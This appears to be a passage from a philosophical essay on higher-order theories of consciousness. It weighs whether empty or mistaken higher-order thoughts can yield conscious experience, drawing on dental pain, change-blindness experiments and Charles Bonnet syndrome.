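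These points are good, but they do not resolve Farrell's worry. He assumed that anyone who feels exactly as migraine sufferers do has a migraine, whereas on Gottlieb's view someone without a migraine can feel that way. Gottlieb could keep Farrell's assumption by saying that the higher-order state is the migraine, much as Raymont suggested about headaches. But then migraines are not first-order states, and the higher-order state has nothing to be about. Gottlieb has not changed the subject, but his theory is as surprising as Rosenthal's.

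Peebles's dilemma suggests a reason why the choice between these replies matters, even if the parties now seem to disagree only about words. Gottlieb once argued that the whole dispute between higher-order and first-order theorists is verbal, but in his *Reply to Commentators* (2020) he says that he began to doubt this shortly after publishing the argument.

### Peebles's dilemma

Either the higher-order state makes another state conscious, or it is itself the conscious state. If it makes another state conscious, a thought about a nonexistent state commits the theorist to conscious states that do not exist. If it is the conscious state, the first-order state contributes nothing to consciousness, as Neander complained, and Peebles argues that the theory then no longer differs from a first-order theory. *A Dilemma for Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* (2009) had already argued that higher-order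 theories can allow misrepresentation only by contradicting themselves or becoming first-order theories.

Brown and Gottlieb's view does not quite collapse into a first-order theory. First-order theorists think that representing the world in the right way is enough for experience, while Brown and Gottlieb think that a person must also represent herself as being in a mental state. They would therefore disagree about an animal that sees its surroundings but cannot represent its own seeing. But Brown and Gottlieb lack an explanation of why representing one's own mind should make such a difference when representing an apple does not. Rosenthal's explanation was that representing a mental state makes a person aware of it, and that the state's being conscious consists in this awareness. Brown and Gottlieb cannot use that explanation if the conscious state is one the person is unaware of.

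A theorist could say that consciousness involves two states in ordinary cases and only one in empty cases. Lane and Liang argue in *Higher-Order Thought and the Problem of Radical Confabulation* that allowing both versions brings no empirical or explanatory advantage. It would also be strange if a perception were an essential part of one experience but absent from another exactly like it.

The other side of the dilemma is weaker than it looks. Someone who thinks that higher-order thoughts make other states conscious can say that an empty thought makes nothing conscious, rather than that it makes a nonexistent state conscious.

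### No conscious state at all

Wilberg holds this position and calls it the No Consciousness Account. Berger describes it in order to criticise it. It follows from the fully relational reading when a higher-order thought is empty, because such a thought makes the state it describes conscious, and here that state does not exist. The woman only seems to be in a conscious state. On this account, the first premise of Block's argument is false, and the theorist can keep the principle that a conscious state is one its owner is aware of being in.

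Wilberg finds support in Rosenthal's remark about having a name on the tip of one's tongue. Someone in this state is aware that she knows who wrote a certain book, but her knowledge that it was Joyce is not conscious. Wilberg infers that a higher-order thought must be at least roughly accurate about what distinguishes its target. Berger replies that the person simply has a different thought, namely that she knows the author's name, and that this thought fits what she is conscious of. This is a good reply, because her thought is incomplete but true, so the example cannot show what happens when a thought is false.

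Berger's main objection to Wilberg's account is that it breaks the link between consciousness and what people report. When someone says she sees a red apple, we and experimenters take this as reliable evidence that she consciously sees one, without first checking her visual system. Berger concludes that all it takes to be in a conscious state is that it seems to you that you are in that state. But trusting reports only requires that they are usually right. We also trust what people say they had for breakfast, although their memories can be false. If empty thoughts are rare, Wilberg can trust people's reports as much as Berger does.

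Wilberg tries to show that a person's reports can differ from her experiences. Someone who unwittingly makes up a story while describing her experience, he says, may describe something that does not correspond to it at all. Berger answers that if she can notice that she is theorising, she can also report how she really feels, and that if she cannot notice it, there is no reason to think that her conscious state differs from the one she seems to be in. The second claim assumes that how things seem to her settles which conscious state she is in. Wilberg denies this and holds that consciousness is a "matter of (rough) correspondence between appearance and reality".

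The problem with Wilberg's account is its use of the word "seems". He grants that it seems to the woman that she is seeing red. Most people would say that if it visually seems to someone that there is red in front of her, she is having an experience. Wilberg needs a kind of seeming that involves no experience, as when it seems to a man on a train that he has left the oven on. The woman's case could be like this, since her thought is only a thought. But she would describe the red as confidently and in as much detail as someone who was seeing it. Wilberg has to say that in the empty case her description comes only from a false belief about herself.

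### Missing targets and misdescribed ones

According to Berger, Wilberg treats an empty thought differently from one that misdescribes its target, since someone who is wrong only about an apple's colour still consciously sees an apple. Rosenthal thinks the distinction is "in an important way arbitrary". People are always in some mental state or other, so if the woman with the empty thought is listening to a passing tram, one could say that her thought is about her hearing the tram and misdescribes it, very badly, as seeing red. One could equally say that a woman who is seeing green but thinks she is seeing red has a thought about a perception of red that does not exist.

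Weisberg and Rosenthal use this to argue that there are no truly empty thoughts, since some state will always be available as a badly described target. This does not help much against Block. If hearing the tram is the conscious state, then the woman consciously hears a tram, and hearing it is like seeing red for her. If she also has an itch, nothing determines whether the itch or the hearing is the target.

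Rosenthal's point is a bigger problem for the existence-only reading, because if any thought can count as having a target, requiring one excludes nothing. The non-relational reading does not need the distinction between a misrepresented state and a missing one, since the experience is like seeing red either way. The strict fully relational reading does not need it either, since a bad enough error and a missing target both leave the woman with no conscious state. Rosenthal's point is a slight problem for Wilberg's feature-by-feature version. The woman listening to the tram is right that she is having some kind of sensation, so her hearing might be conscious as a sensation of no particular sense.

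One way to restore the distinction is to say that a thought is about the mental state that caused it, so a thought that no other mental state caused would be empty. But the man who unconsciously notices the spring in his step and infers that he is cheerful might not be cheerful at all, and the spring might come from his new shoes. His perception of his walking would then have caused the thought, but it would be odd to say that the thought is about that perception. A better rule would also require the state to resemble the thought's description of it to some extent, and resemblance comes in degrees. So Rosenthal seems to be right that there is no sharp line, although the clearest cases on each side still differ.

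### The unicorn argument

Mandik's main argument, which he calls the Unicorn, would undermine the theory even in the accurate scenario. It begins with three claims that cannot all be true:

- A relation can hold only between things that exist.
- People can think about things that do not exist, such as unicorns.
- Thinking about something is a relation between a thinker and that thing.

Mandik denies that thinking about something is a relation. He argues that "thinking about" means the same whether or not its object exists, so even thinking about a real horse is not a relation to the horse. He compares it to the idiom "kick the bucket". Someone who dies has kicked the bucket without standing in any relation to a bucket, even if he died from kicking one. Mandik concludes that there is no such property as being thought about or, more generally, being represented, so being conscious cannot be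 the property of being represented by a higher-order thought.

One reply is that higher-order thoughts pick out mental states the way "this" picks out an object. "This" arguably expresses no thought when there is nothing to point to, so empty higher-order thoughts would be impossible. But suppose that the woman has an exact double on a distant planet, who is looking at an exactly similar leaf. Each would be pointing to her own perception, so their thoughts would have different contents, although their experiences would presumably be alike. Mandik concludes that the content of such thoughts cannot determine what an experience is like, which Rosenthal's theory requires it to do.

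The argument does not threaten Brown or Gottlieb, who rely on the person representing something, not on something being represented. The fully relational reading seems most exposed, because it requires a relation between the thought and its target. But its defenders can appeal to a different relation, fitting, and say that a perception is conscious if it fits a suitable higher-order thought that the perceiver has. A police description of a tall man with a scar may fit nobody, so issuing it does not relate the police to any particular man. If there is a tall man with a scar, though, he fits the description, and fitting is a relation between two things that exist.

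Mandik considers a similar concession, on which a thought happens to stand in a relation to its object when the object exists. He objects that a thought stands in countless relations to its object, and that the only reason to single one out would be that the thought is about that object. But the choice of fitting is not arbitrary, because fitting is what makes the thought true. One drawback is that a perception could become conscious merely because a higher-order thought happened to describe it correctly. The defender could exclude such cases by requiring that the perception also help cause the thought.

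## Pain felt in a tooth whose nerve is dead

Whether anyone actually has an empty or badly mistaken higher-order thought is an empirical question. Rosenthal's most dramatic example is a dental patient who complains of pain when the drilling starts, although the nerve in the tooth is dead or an anaesthetic has blocked it. The dentist explains that the patient is probably feeling a mixture of vibration and fear. When the drilling resumes, the patient feels only the vibration and hears the noise. According to Rosenthal, patients still remember the earlier sensation as pain.

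On Rosenthal's theory, the fear and the vibration led the patient to think "I am in pain", which was false. The experience was still just like being in pain, because what an experience is like depends on the higher-order thought. The explanation changed what the patient thought about the sensation, so the patient stopped feeling pain even though the drill and the tooth were the same as before.

The fully relational reading implies that the patient was not in conscious pain. That is harder to accept than the corresponding claim about the green leaf. Few people would admit that a pain they had just complained of was not a conscious pain, though they may admit that they were wrong about the exact colour they were experiencing.

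The example can count as either an empty thought or a mismatch. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry presents it as a case in which a higher-order thought alone is enough for conscious pain. Lane and Liang, discussing Rosenthal's 2002 version, take the thought to misdescribe the vibration as pain. On the existence-only reading, the thought would make the sensation of vibration conscious. On Wilberg's feature-by-feature version, the patient might have a conscious sensation in the mouth, but not a conscious pain.

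### The clinical evidence

There is little clinical evidence for this example. Rosenthal's 2018 paper gives no case report, number of patients or explanation of how anyone established that the nerve was dead. The two studies it cites as independent support are laboratory experiments on expectation, not studies of dental patients. Rosenthal calls the phenomenon "dental fear", a term that in dentistry usually means fear of dental treatment.

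Better evidence links fear to dental pain. *Clinical and Psychosocial Predisposing Factors Associated With Anaesthesia Failure* found that patients who were at least somewhat afraid before root canal treatment were more likely to report pain during it, with an odds ratio of 1.48. If 20 percent of unafraid patients reported pain, for example, about 27 percent of fearful patients would. But the study does not show that fear caused the pain. Fearful patients tend to put off treatment, and more advanced disease may be harder to treat painlessly.

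These results also do not show that anyone felt pain without a working nerve. Anaesthetics sometimes fail. Hall (2003), in *Eliminating fear in dentistry*, describes patients who are difficult or impossible to numb completely, and says he is one of them. Even when the nerve inside a tooth is dead, the tooth can cause ordinary pain, because the ligament that holds the root in place also has nerves. Rosenthal's example would be secure only if a dentist had ruled out both failed anaesthesia and pain from the ligament.

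The patients' memories are also weaker evidence than they may seem. According to the review *Patient-Centered Endodontic Outcomes*, fearful patients are more likely both to experience and to remember more pain. So a patient might remember a frightening vibration as painful even if it did not feel painful at the time.

Rosenthal calls the case exotic and does not want the argument for misrepresentation to depend on it. It is still useful to ask what would explain the case if it happened as he describes.

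### Four explanations

Lane and Liang suggest that the patients may be using the wrong word. Fear and vibration are unpleasant, and patients are not good at naming different kinds of unpleasantness, so they may call the mixture "pain". The Stanford Encyclopedia entry mentions two other possibilities, that the patient may be vividly imagining pain or that expecting pain may produce a real first-order pain.

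| Explanation | What the patient feels | Is there a first-order pain? | Is the patient wrong about being in pain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False higher-order thought | Something just like pain | No | Yes |
| Wrong word | Fear and vibration | No | Only about what to call it |
| Vivid imagining | An image of pain | No | Yes, if the patient takes it for real pain |
| Expectation | Pain | Yes | No |

All four explanations can account for why the complaint stops. Once patients know that the tooth cannot hurt, they may stop having the false thought, choose a better word, stop imagining pain or stop expecting it. Their memories are more useful for deciding between the explanations. Someone who calls a turquoise vase green and is corrected will usually agree that her earlier description was wrong. If the patients had only used the wrong word, we would expect them to say that the earlier sensation was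 not pain after all. According to Rosenthal, they do not. This counts somewhat against the wrong-word explanation, but the evidence is weaker because fear distorts memories of pain.

Imagining is also a weak explanation, at least in its simplest form. People can usually tell imagining a toothache from having one, and imagining a pain rarely makes anyone ask a dentist to stop. A defender could say that fear makes the image so vivid that the patient mistakes it for a pain. But she would then be wrong about her own mental state, which is the kind of error Rosenthal is looking for.

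The expectation explanation is different, because it removes the error. A first-order pain is a state of the person's mind, not of the tooth, so something other than the nerve may cause it. People who have lost a hand sometimes feel its nails digging painfully into its palm. Lane and Liang report that the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran treated such patients with a mirror that made the missing hand seem to be back. Six out of ten felt the hand move, and four could unclench it, which relieved the pain. Lane and Liang see no obvious sensory state here for a higher-order thought to be about. But the absence of a hand shows only that the pain does not come from a hand, and the brain may still be producing a first-order pain.

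### What expectation can do to pain

One experiment Rosenthal cites comes from *The Subjective Experience of Pain* (2005), by Koyama, McHaffie and colleagues. Ten volunteers learned that the delay after a cue indicated how hot a probe on the leg would become. When the experimenters applied the hottest setting after a delay that signaled milder heat, the volunteers rated the pain about 28 percent lower than when they expected the full heat. Brain scans showed less activity in regions that respond to painful heat, including the primary somatosensory cortex, which processes touch and other bodily sensations.

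Rosenthal cites this study in support of the dental example, but it fits the expectation explanation better. If expectation had affected only the volunteers' higher-order thoughts, there would be no particular reason for the somatosensory response to fall as well. More likely, expecting less heat weakened the first-order pain, and the volunteers described the weaker pain correctly. The review *Effects of psychological state on pain perception in the dental environment* supports this account. It reports that psychological factors activate the brain's own systems for regulating pain, including some that opiate painkillers also stimulate.

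The result also undermines another of Rosenthal's arguments. He cites a 2008 study by Gray and Wegner, in which people felt more intense pain when they thought someone had inflicted it on purpose. He assumes that identical stimuli cause identical pains, and concludes that people must have been wrong about how intense their pain was in one of the two conditions. But if expectation can change the pain itself, so can a belief about someone's intentions, and the people in the study may have been right about their pain in both conditions.

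However, Koyama and colleagues always applied real heat, so their experiment shows that expectation can reduce a pain, not that it can create one. *Cerebral Activation during Hypnotically Induced and Imagined Pain* (2004), by Derbyshire, Whalley and colleagues, comes closer to the dental case. It tested eight volunteers, all highly responsive to hypnosis, in three conditions. In the first, a probe on the hand delivered painful heat. In the second, the volunteers received a hypnotic suggestion that the probe was hot when it was not. In the third, they only imagined the pain. The suggestion produced reports of pain, along with activity in the thalamus, insula and anterior cingulate cortex, much as painful heat does. Imagining the pain produced much less activity in these regions.

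This favours expectation over imagining and makes a real first-order pain more likely than a false thought, but it is not conclusive. Those regions also respond to things other than pain, and the suggestion activated parts of the prefrontal cortex, where Rosenthal thinks higher-order thoughts probably occur. A hypnotic suggestion to a highly responsive volunteer may also work differently from a nervous patient's expectation.

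*Different Brain Responses to Pain and Its Expectation in the Dental Chair* (2015) used a more realistic setting, measuring activity near the surface of the brain in 21 patients as a hypersensitive tooth was gradually cooled until it hurt. The design can compare waiting for pain with having it, but it cannot show whether expectation alone would hurt, because the teeth were alive and the cold was real. The obvious next experiment would use patients whose teeth can no longer produce pain. If a patient reported pain and the brain activity looked like that of someone with toothache, expectation would be the best explanation. If the activity looked like that of someone who felt only fear and vibration, Rosenthal's explanation and the wrong-word explanation would both gain support.

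### Pain that no longer matters

Lycan, when he still defended inner perception, offered a different example. Some patients on morphine say their pain feels just as it did before but they no longer care about it. He suggested that these patients might have no first-order pain at all, although it still seems to them that they do.

A pain has a location, an intensity and a quality such as burning or throbbing, and it is usually unpleasant. Morphine may reduce only the unpleasantness, which is a more natural interpretation than Lycan's. The patients would then have a real first-order pain that lacks one of its usual features, and they would be right to say both that it was still there and that it no longer bothered them. Lycan's interpretation would follow if a state had to bother someone to be a pain, but the patients' reports would be a reason to doubt that requirement.

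The reports also depend on memory. A patient who says a pain feels the same has to compare it with how it felt before the drug, and someone who no longer cares about a pain may not compare carefully. So the example does not establish an error about a present experience.

Even if Lycan was right, his example would be hard to reconcile with Rosenthal's. The morphine patients and the dental patients would both seem to themselves to be in pain when they were not, but only the dental patients would mind. The dental patients are frightened, which suggests that fear, rather than awareness of a supposed pain, makes their experience so unpleasant.

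### Why a thought should hurt

Block argued that empty thoughts make higher-order theories contradictory. He also objected that merely thinking one is in pain should not matter the way pain does. Pain is awful, demands attention, puts the body on alert and makes people desperate for it to stop. Thoughts do not generally have the effects of the things they are about. Thinking that one has eaten lunch provides no energy, and it is not clear why thinking that one is in pain should be any different.

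Rosenthal and Weisberg replied to Block in the same 2011 issue of *Analysis*. They argued that consciousness concerns how a person's mental life appears to her, so if she seems to herself to be in pain, that is enough for conscious pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry raises a reasonable doubt about whether this fully answers Block. One can still ask why the appearance of pain should be awful.

A better reply starts by denying that the higher-order thought must have all the effects of pain. On Rosenthal's theory, an unconscious pain can make a sleeper change position, and a headache can keep affecting someone whose attention is elsewhere. A theorist can attribute such effects to the first-order pain and predict that they will be missing when the higher-order thought occurs without one. The theory would then have to explain only why the experience is unpleasant and why the person wants it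 to end.

False thoughts about oneself can cause real distress. A student who wrongly believes she has failed an exam may be miserable. Similarly, a patient who thinks she is in pain, and does not want to be, will want the dentist to stop. But this explains her reaction, not why the pain is awful. O'Sullivan and Schroer (2012) argue in *Painful Reasons* that pain has the effects it does because it hurts, rather than hurting because it has those effects. If they are right, a higher-order theorist cannot say that a thought hurts because it makes people want something to stop, and must instead say that the patient's experience is awful because the thought represents her as being in an awful state.

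This is consistent with the rest of Rosenthal's theory, since a thought about seeing red is supposed to make an experience like seeing red in the same way. But some thoughts with the same content do not hurt. If a doctor uses a brain scan to persuade a man that he has an awful pain of which he is otherwise unaware, the man may worry, but he does not feel the pain. Rosenthal can exclude this example because the man's awareness of the pain does not seem direct. However, nothing in the theory explains why a harmless thought should become agonising when a person cannot tell where it came from, so Block's question remains unanswered.

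The dental example does not help Rosenthal answer Block. The patient has a real first-order fear, which is unpleasant and alarming in its own right, so the awfulness need not come from a thought about pain. To answer him, a higher-order theorist would need a case in which a calm person suffers from a pain that is not there.

The fully relational reading avoids Block's objection because it holds that every conscious pain includes a first-order pain, which can be awful in itself. If expectation gave the dental patient a real pain, this reading can also accept the patient's complaint as true. If the patient had only fear and vibration, a defender of this reading has to say that the suffering was real but the patient was wrong to call it pain.

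## Failing to notice a change that the visual system registers

Rosenthal considers the dental case exotic and thinks ordinary vision provides much stronger evidence that people can be wrong about their own mental states. People with healthy eyes often miss large changes in a scene they are looking at, which psychologists call change blindness. Weisberg and Rosenthal call it a "dramatic case" of inaccurate awareness, as does Rosenthal's 2026 encyclopedia entry. Weisberg and Rosenthal add that even occasional errors of this kind would be enough to support higher-order theories.

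Suppose a woman is looking at a photograph of a kitchen, and a red mug in it turns green without her noticing. The argument that she misrepresents her own perception has four steps.

1. After the change, she is aware of herself as seeing a red mug.
2. After the change, her visual system registers that the mug is green.
3. Registering green is a perception of green, and her awareness is about this perception.
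4. So she is aware of herself as seeing red when she is seeing green.

Weisberg and Rosenthal give the first two steps and the conclusion. They support the first with John Grimes's 1996 experiments and the second with Fernandez-Duque and Thornton's *Change Detection Without Awareness* (2000). The conclusion does not follow without the third step, because a person's visual system might process a colour without her seeing it, and she might have more than one visual state for her awareness to be about.

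### Changing a picture during an eye movement

A sudden change usually causes a flicker or movement that draws attention to it. Grimes hid this signal by altering details of photographs during saccades, the rapid jumps the eyes make from point to point. According to the psychologist Daniel Simons (2000), Grimes had people study photographs of natural scenes for a memory test, and half of the observers did not notice when two cowboys on a bench exchanged heads.

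For more than two decades nobody replicated this work. Then a group that included Rosenthal repeated it in Florida and Hong Kong (Odegaard, Lee and colleagues, *Detecting changes in visual scenes during saccades*, 2022). Forty-two people, half in each place, looked at 100 pictures. Their main task was to remember details, but they also had to report any change they noticed. In half of the pictures, one object changed during a saccade.

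In Lee, Sans, Ng and colleagues' *Change detection and saccades* (2025), participants missed about half of the changes. In a second experiment, participants were more likely to notice a change if it altered the meaning of the scene or put something out of place.

The most important result for Rosenthal's argument is that people who missed a change chose the old feature about as often as the new one when asked which they had been aware of. So about half of their answers give no sign of misrepresentation, because the feature they reported was the one in front of them after the change. Guessing would also produce an even split.

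They were not only guessing, though, because their answers depended on where they had looked. Participants who looked at the changed object afterwards were more likely to report the new feature, and those who did not were more likely to report the old one. This is awkward for Rosenthal, who needs people to be aware of seeing a red mug while their visual systems clearly register a green one. People tend to report green when they have looked directly at the changed mug, which gives the visual system its best information about it. Those who report red have often not looked at the mug since it changed, so their visual systems may have registered the new colour poorly or not at all. Someone who looked straight at the green mug and still reported red would be a better example for Rosenthal, but a few such answers could be guesses.

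### Choosing the rectangle that changed

Fernandez-Duque and Thornton tested whether people register changes they do not notice. Twenty students saw 16 rectangles, half horizontal and half vertical. The screen went blank for a quarter of a second, and when the rectangles came back, one had turned 90 degrees. The experimenters then marked that rectangle and the one diagonally opposite. Students had to choose the one that had changed, guessing if necessary, and then say whether they had noticed a change. They said yes on 29 percent of trials in the block where they were to do so only if they had seen the rectangle turn, and on 45 percent in the block where they were to do so if they had noticed or felt any change.

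When participants said no, they still chose the right rectangle 57 percent of the time under the strict instructions and 55 percent under the looser ones, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. In another experiment, 16 students saw rectangles arranged in a ring, and the scores were 58 percent with 12 rectangles and 63 percent with eight.

All 16 students beat chance with eight rectangles, but the effect is small. If a student either knows the answer or guesses blindly on each trial, a score of 63 percent means that she knows it on 26 percent of trials, because 26 plus half of the other 74 is 63. A score of 55 percent means that she knows it on only 10 percent. So on most trials there is no evidence that the students registered where the change was.

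Some students may also have noticed a change but reported none. Fernandez-Duque and Thornton have some evidence against this. When students noticed a change, they identified a new object faster at the same place (684 milliseconds) than at the opposite place (701 milliseconds). When they reported no change, the times were 646 and 645 milliseconds. If many of those reports had been wrong, some of the advantage for the same place should have remained.

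### Ruling out the rectangles that stayed the same

A student can also beat chance without registering the change. Suppose she keeps track of two of the eight rectangles, and neither turns. She sees no change, but she knows that those two stayed the same. If the experimenters then mark one of them and a rectangle she wasn't tracking, she can work out that the second one must have changed.

Fernandez-Duque and Thornton mentioned this possibility in a footnote, and Mitroff, Simons and Franconeri, in *The Siren Song of Implicit Change Detection* (2002), made it the centre of their criticism. Suppose there are N rectangles and the student keeps track of A of them, none of which changes. The chance that the marked rectangle that did not change is one of those she kept track of is h = A/(N − 1). In that case she is sure to be right, and otherwise she has an even chance, so her probability of choosing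 correctly is

P = h + (1 − h)/2.

With two of eight rectangles, h is 2/7 and P is about 64 percent. The strategy predicts the students' scores closely.

| Number of rectangles | Actual score when students reported no change | Predicted score if they ruled out two rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 63% | 64% |
| 12 | 58% | 59% |
| 16 | 55% or 57%, depending on instructions | 57% |

Mitroff and colleagues then ran an experiment with eight striped discs, one of which changed repeatedly. When people in one group had not seen the change, they guessed which disc had changed. Another group pointed out every disc they were sure had stayed the same. After six repetitions, the first group guessed correctly 26 percent of the time, against a chance level of 12.5 percent. Someone who ruled out as many discs as the second group did, then guessed among the rest, would have been right 27 percent of the time.

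In their reply, *Explicit Mechanisms Do Not Account for Implicit Localization and Identification of Change* (2003), Fernandez-Duque and Thornton point out that the prediction depends heavily on how many rectangles a student can track. Tracking one rectangle instead of two halves the predicted advantage over chance, and tracking three increases it by half. They also tested the strategy directly by asking nine students to choose the marked rectangle opposite the one that had changed. Students who know which rectangle stayed the same should do well at this, but when they noticed no change, they succeeded only 46 percent of the time, with a confidence interval from 40 to 53 percent. The formula predicts 64 percent for a student who tracks two rectangles and 57 percent for one who tracks only one. Nine people is a small sample, and the roundabout instructions may have discouraged some of them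 from using the strategy, but ruling out rectangles now seems unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Which way the rectangle turned

Rosenthal needs the visual system to register the new feature, not just where the change happened. Thornton and Fernandez-Duque came closer to testing for this in *An implicit measure of undetected change* (2000). After one rectangle in a ring had turned, the experimenters briefly marked a rectangle, and people had to say quickly whether it was horizontal or vertical. They made more errors if the marked rectangle's orientation differed from the changed one's new orientation, even when they had not noticed the change. In their 2003 reply, Fernandez-Duque and Thornton explain this as priming, in which an unnoticed turn to vertical makes people readier to answer "vertical".

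Mitroff and colleagues got the same result when they repeated the experiment. When participants didn't notice the change, they made errors on 26 percent of trials if the orientations agreed and 40 percent if they differed. But the marked rectangle was always either the changed one or the one opposite, and most participants realised this. When the experimenters made the position of the marked rectangle independent of the change, the error rate was about 39 percent whether or not the orientations agreed.

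But the effect had also disappeared for changes that people did notice, so the new version was probably too hard to reveal any effect. Fernandez-Duque and Thornton kept the positions independent but marked the rectangle for twice as long and encouraged quick answers. Their eight participants made errors on 8 percent of trials when the orientations agreed and 12 percent when they differed, even though they had not noticed the change. The gap was larger with the shorter marking time and 11 other participants. In a 2006 paper that Weisberg and Rosenthal also cite, Laloyaux, Destrebecqz and Cleeremans tried to correct the methodological problems that both sides had identified, and they too found that unnoticed changes influenced people's answers.

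Later researchers have mostly accepted that people can detect changes unconsciously. *Implicit Detection Observation in Different Features, Exposure Duration, and Delay* (2021) treats the question as settled and examines which conditions affect the ability. Ramey, Henderson and Yonelinas (2022), in *Eye movements dissociate between perceiving, sensing, and unconscious change detection in scenes*, distinguish unconscious detection from sensing, in which a person knows that something changed but not what. This is a reason for caution about some of the evidence, because a person who faintly senses a change may say that she saw none.

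For example, in *Eye movements and visual memory*, Henderson and Hollingworth altered scenes during saccades, much as Grimes did, and found that people looked longer when they failed to report a change. But a longer look might reflect a vague suspicion that something had changed. In one experiment by Mitroff and colleagues, people who wrongly said that two displays were the same took longer to answer than people who rightly said so (1,040 versus 937 milliseconds). They were also less confident, and after confidence was taken into account, the presence of a change explained only another 2.4 percent of the variation in response times.

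### Seeing the new feature without noticing the change

Mitroff and colleagues also point out that a person must compare what she sees now with what she saw before to detect a change, but not to register the new feature. This helps Rosenthal, who needs only the registration. It would be surprising if the visual system of someone looking straight at a green mug did not register green, so his second step would probably hold even if his critics were right about every experiment with rectangles.

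However, the same point also suggests that the woman may be right about what she is experiencing at each moment. She may consciously see a red mug, then a green one, and never compare the two. Her only mistake would be to think that the picture has stayed the same. This would explain why participants who missed a change and then looked at the object tended to report the new feature. The new view may also replace the old one, leaving her nothing to compare, which is one explanation of change blindness that Simons discusses.

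Participants who report the old feature may be remembering it. In an experiment that Mitroff and colleagues describe, a man holding a basketball asked pedestrians for directions. A group of people then walked between them, and one secretly took the ball. Most of the pedestrians did not mention any change, but many remembered the ball and could describe it when asked leading questions. Nothing suggests that they still seemed to see a basketball after it had gone. Someone who reports a red mug may similarly be describing what they saw in the first few seconds of looking at the picture.

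An experimenter could ask the woman what colour the mug looks now, but the question would make her look at it, and she would probably say green. Rosenthal's claim is about the moments before anyone asks. If she is aware of herself as seeing red during those moments, the first step is true, but the conclusion does not follow. Her visual system may not have fully updated, leaving a perception of red alongside a new signal for green. Her awareness of seeing red would then be accurate, and the error would be in her perception of the mug.

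Grimes's own hypothesis fits this possibility. He thought that the brain fills in the visual gaps that eye movements cause, according to *Replication and Extension of Crucial John Grimes Experiment*, the Templeton World Charity Foundation's description of the project it funded. If the brain fills these gaps with the old colour, it may produce a first-order perception of red, much as expectation may produce a first-order pain.

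Rosenthal could reply that the woman also has a perception of green that she is not aware of. That may be true, but being unaware of a perception is different from misdescribing it.

It is also unclear whether the signal for green would count as a perception. In the experiments with rectangles, an unnoticed vertical rectangle can make people readier to say "vertical", but this does not require their visual systems to represent which rectangle is vertical. Dretske doubts that the visual states of blindsight patients are detailed enough to be perceptions, and the same doubt applies here. This objection is weaker against Rosenthal than the previous one. If the woman has no perception of green and no remaining perception of red, her thought that she is seeing red is empty. Weisberg and Rosenthal treat being aware of a state that does not occur as a special case of misrepresentation, so they could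 still use her case as an example. The argument therefore depends mostly on whether a perception of red remains.

The existing evidence cannot settle this because the two halves of the argument come from different experiments. Fernandez-Duque and Thornton measured what people registered without asking which orientation the changed rectangle had seemed to have. Lee and colleagues did ask people which feature they had been aware of, but the answers do not show what their visual systems had registered.

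A better experiment would combine the two. Experimenters could remove the picture just after a person looked at the green mug, ask her what colour the mug had seemed at that last moment, and test whether she identified red or green patches more easily. If she said red but only green patches were easier, Rosenthal's interpretation would be the most natural. If red patches were easier too, a perception of red might have remained, but having seen red a few seconds earlier might also have primed her.

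### Whether only a higher-order theory can explain it

Weisberg and Rosenthal doubt that any other theory of consciousness could readily explain how a person's awareness of seeing an object can differ from the object's effect on her visual system. But a first-order theory can also allow for this difference. According to the global workspace theory, for example, a state is conscious if its content is available to many processes in the brain, such as memory, reasoning and speech. A perception of red might be available in this way while a signal for green remained within the visual system. The woman would then say "red", and green would have some influence on her responses, but she would not have misrepresented anything. Neither explanation has yet been shown to be correct, but change blindness is not evidence that only Rosenthal's theory can accommodate.

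If his interpretation is right, anyone who accepts the fully relational reading must also accept the uncomfortable conclusion that the woman has no conscious experience of the mug's colour. Healthy people might then often lose part of their experience without realising it, since people in the Grimes replication missed about half of the changes. But a defender of the reading can avoid this conclusion by accepting either of the simpler explanations, that she consciously sees green without comparing it with red or that she still has a perception of red.

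The philosopher Asger Kirkeby-Hinrup (2022), in *Is Higher-Order Misrepresentation Empirically Plausible?*, notes that earlier empirical arguments for misrepresentation have met with objections, and tries to support it without relying on any particular phenomenon. He reasons that the brain produces conscious states and that brain processes can go wrong, so a faulty process may sometimes produce a higher-order state that misdescribes its target. He compares this to a messenger whose letters get wet, so that the ink runs and the recipient reads something different from what the sender wrote. He also considers the reply that a faulty process would produce no conscious state, but thinks current knowledge of the brain supports this less well than misrepresentation.

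His argument makes such errors plausible, but it does not show that change blindness is an example. By corruption he means processing that is abnormal compared with neurotypical people's, and neurotypical people often miss changes. It is more natural to look for the kind of error he describes in people with brain damage.

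## Blind patients who report seeing

People who go blind sometimes still report visual experiences. In Charles Bonnet syndrome, people who have lost much or all of their sight have vivid hallucinations, which they usually know are not real. In Anton's syndrome, blind people insist that they can see. Either condition might provide real examples of empty higher-order thoughts, because the patients think they are in visual states that their brains may no longer be able to produce.

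A person can hallucinate a face without being wrong about her own mind. She is wrong if she believes there is a face in front of her, but she may be right that she is in a visual state that represents a face. Her higher-order thought is empty only if she is not in that state, so the argument depends on whether her visual system still produces it.

### Hallucinations after damage to the visual cortex

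Charles Bonnet syndrome usually results from eye diseases such as macular degeneration and glaucoma, according to *Resting-state functional connectivity and cortical thickness characterization of a patient*. People with these diseases still have a visual cortex that could produce the hallucinated images, so Lau and Brown, in *The Emperor's New Phenomenology*, rely on a rare form of the syndrome that follows damage to the occipital lobes at the back of the brain. This damage includes the primary visual cortex, or V1, part of which blindsight patients have lost. Lau and Brown cite three clinical reports, two of which concern blindness in half of the visual field. Patients with the rare form hallucinate faces, familiar people, objects and complex geometrical designs, and can say precisely what they see. They think clearly and accept that something is wrong with their vision.

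Lau and Brown use these patients against first-order theories:

1. The patients have conscious visual experiences.
2. First-order visual states depend on signals that return to V1 from later visual areas.
3. The patients' V1 is damaged, so they lack the relevant first-order states.
4. So people can have conscious visual experiences without the relevant first-order states.

If the argument works, some higher mechanism, probably in the prefrontal cortex, produces the hallucinations. The patients would then be real cases of empty higher-order thoughts accompanied by experience.

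In support of the first premise, Lau and Brown argue that it would be outlandish to say that the patients only think they are having these experiences. Some philosophers have said this about dreams, which people usually report after waking, but patients with Charles Bonnet syndrome can describe a hallucination while it is happening. Their minds are otherwise sound, so there is no more reason to doubt their reports than anyone else's. A critic could say that their experience is only a faint version of normal seeing, but Lau and Brown reply that even a faint experience without a first-order state would refute a first-order theory.

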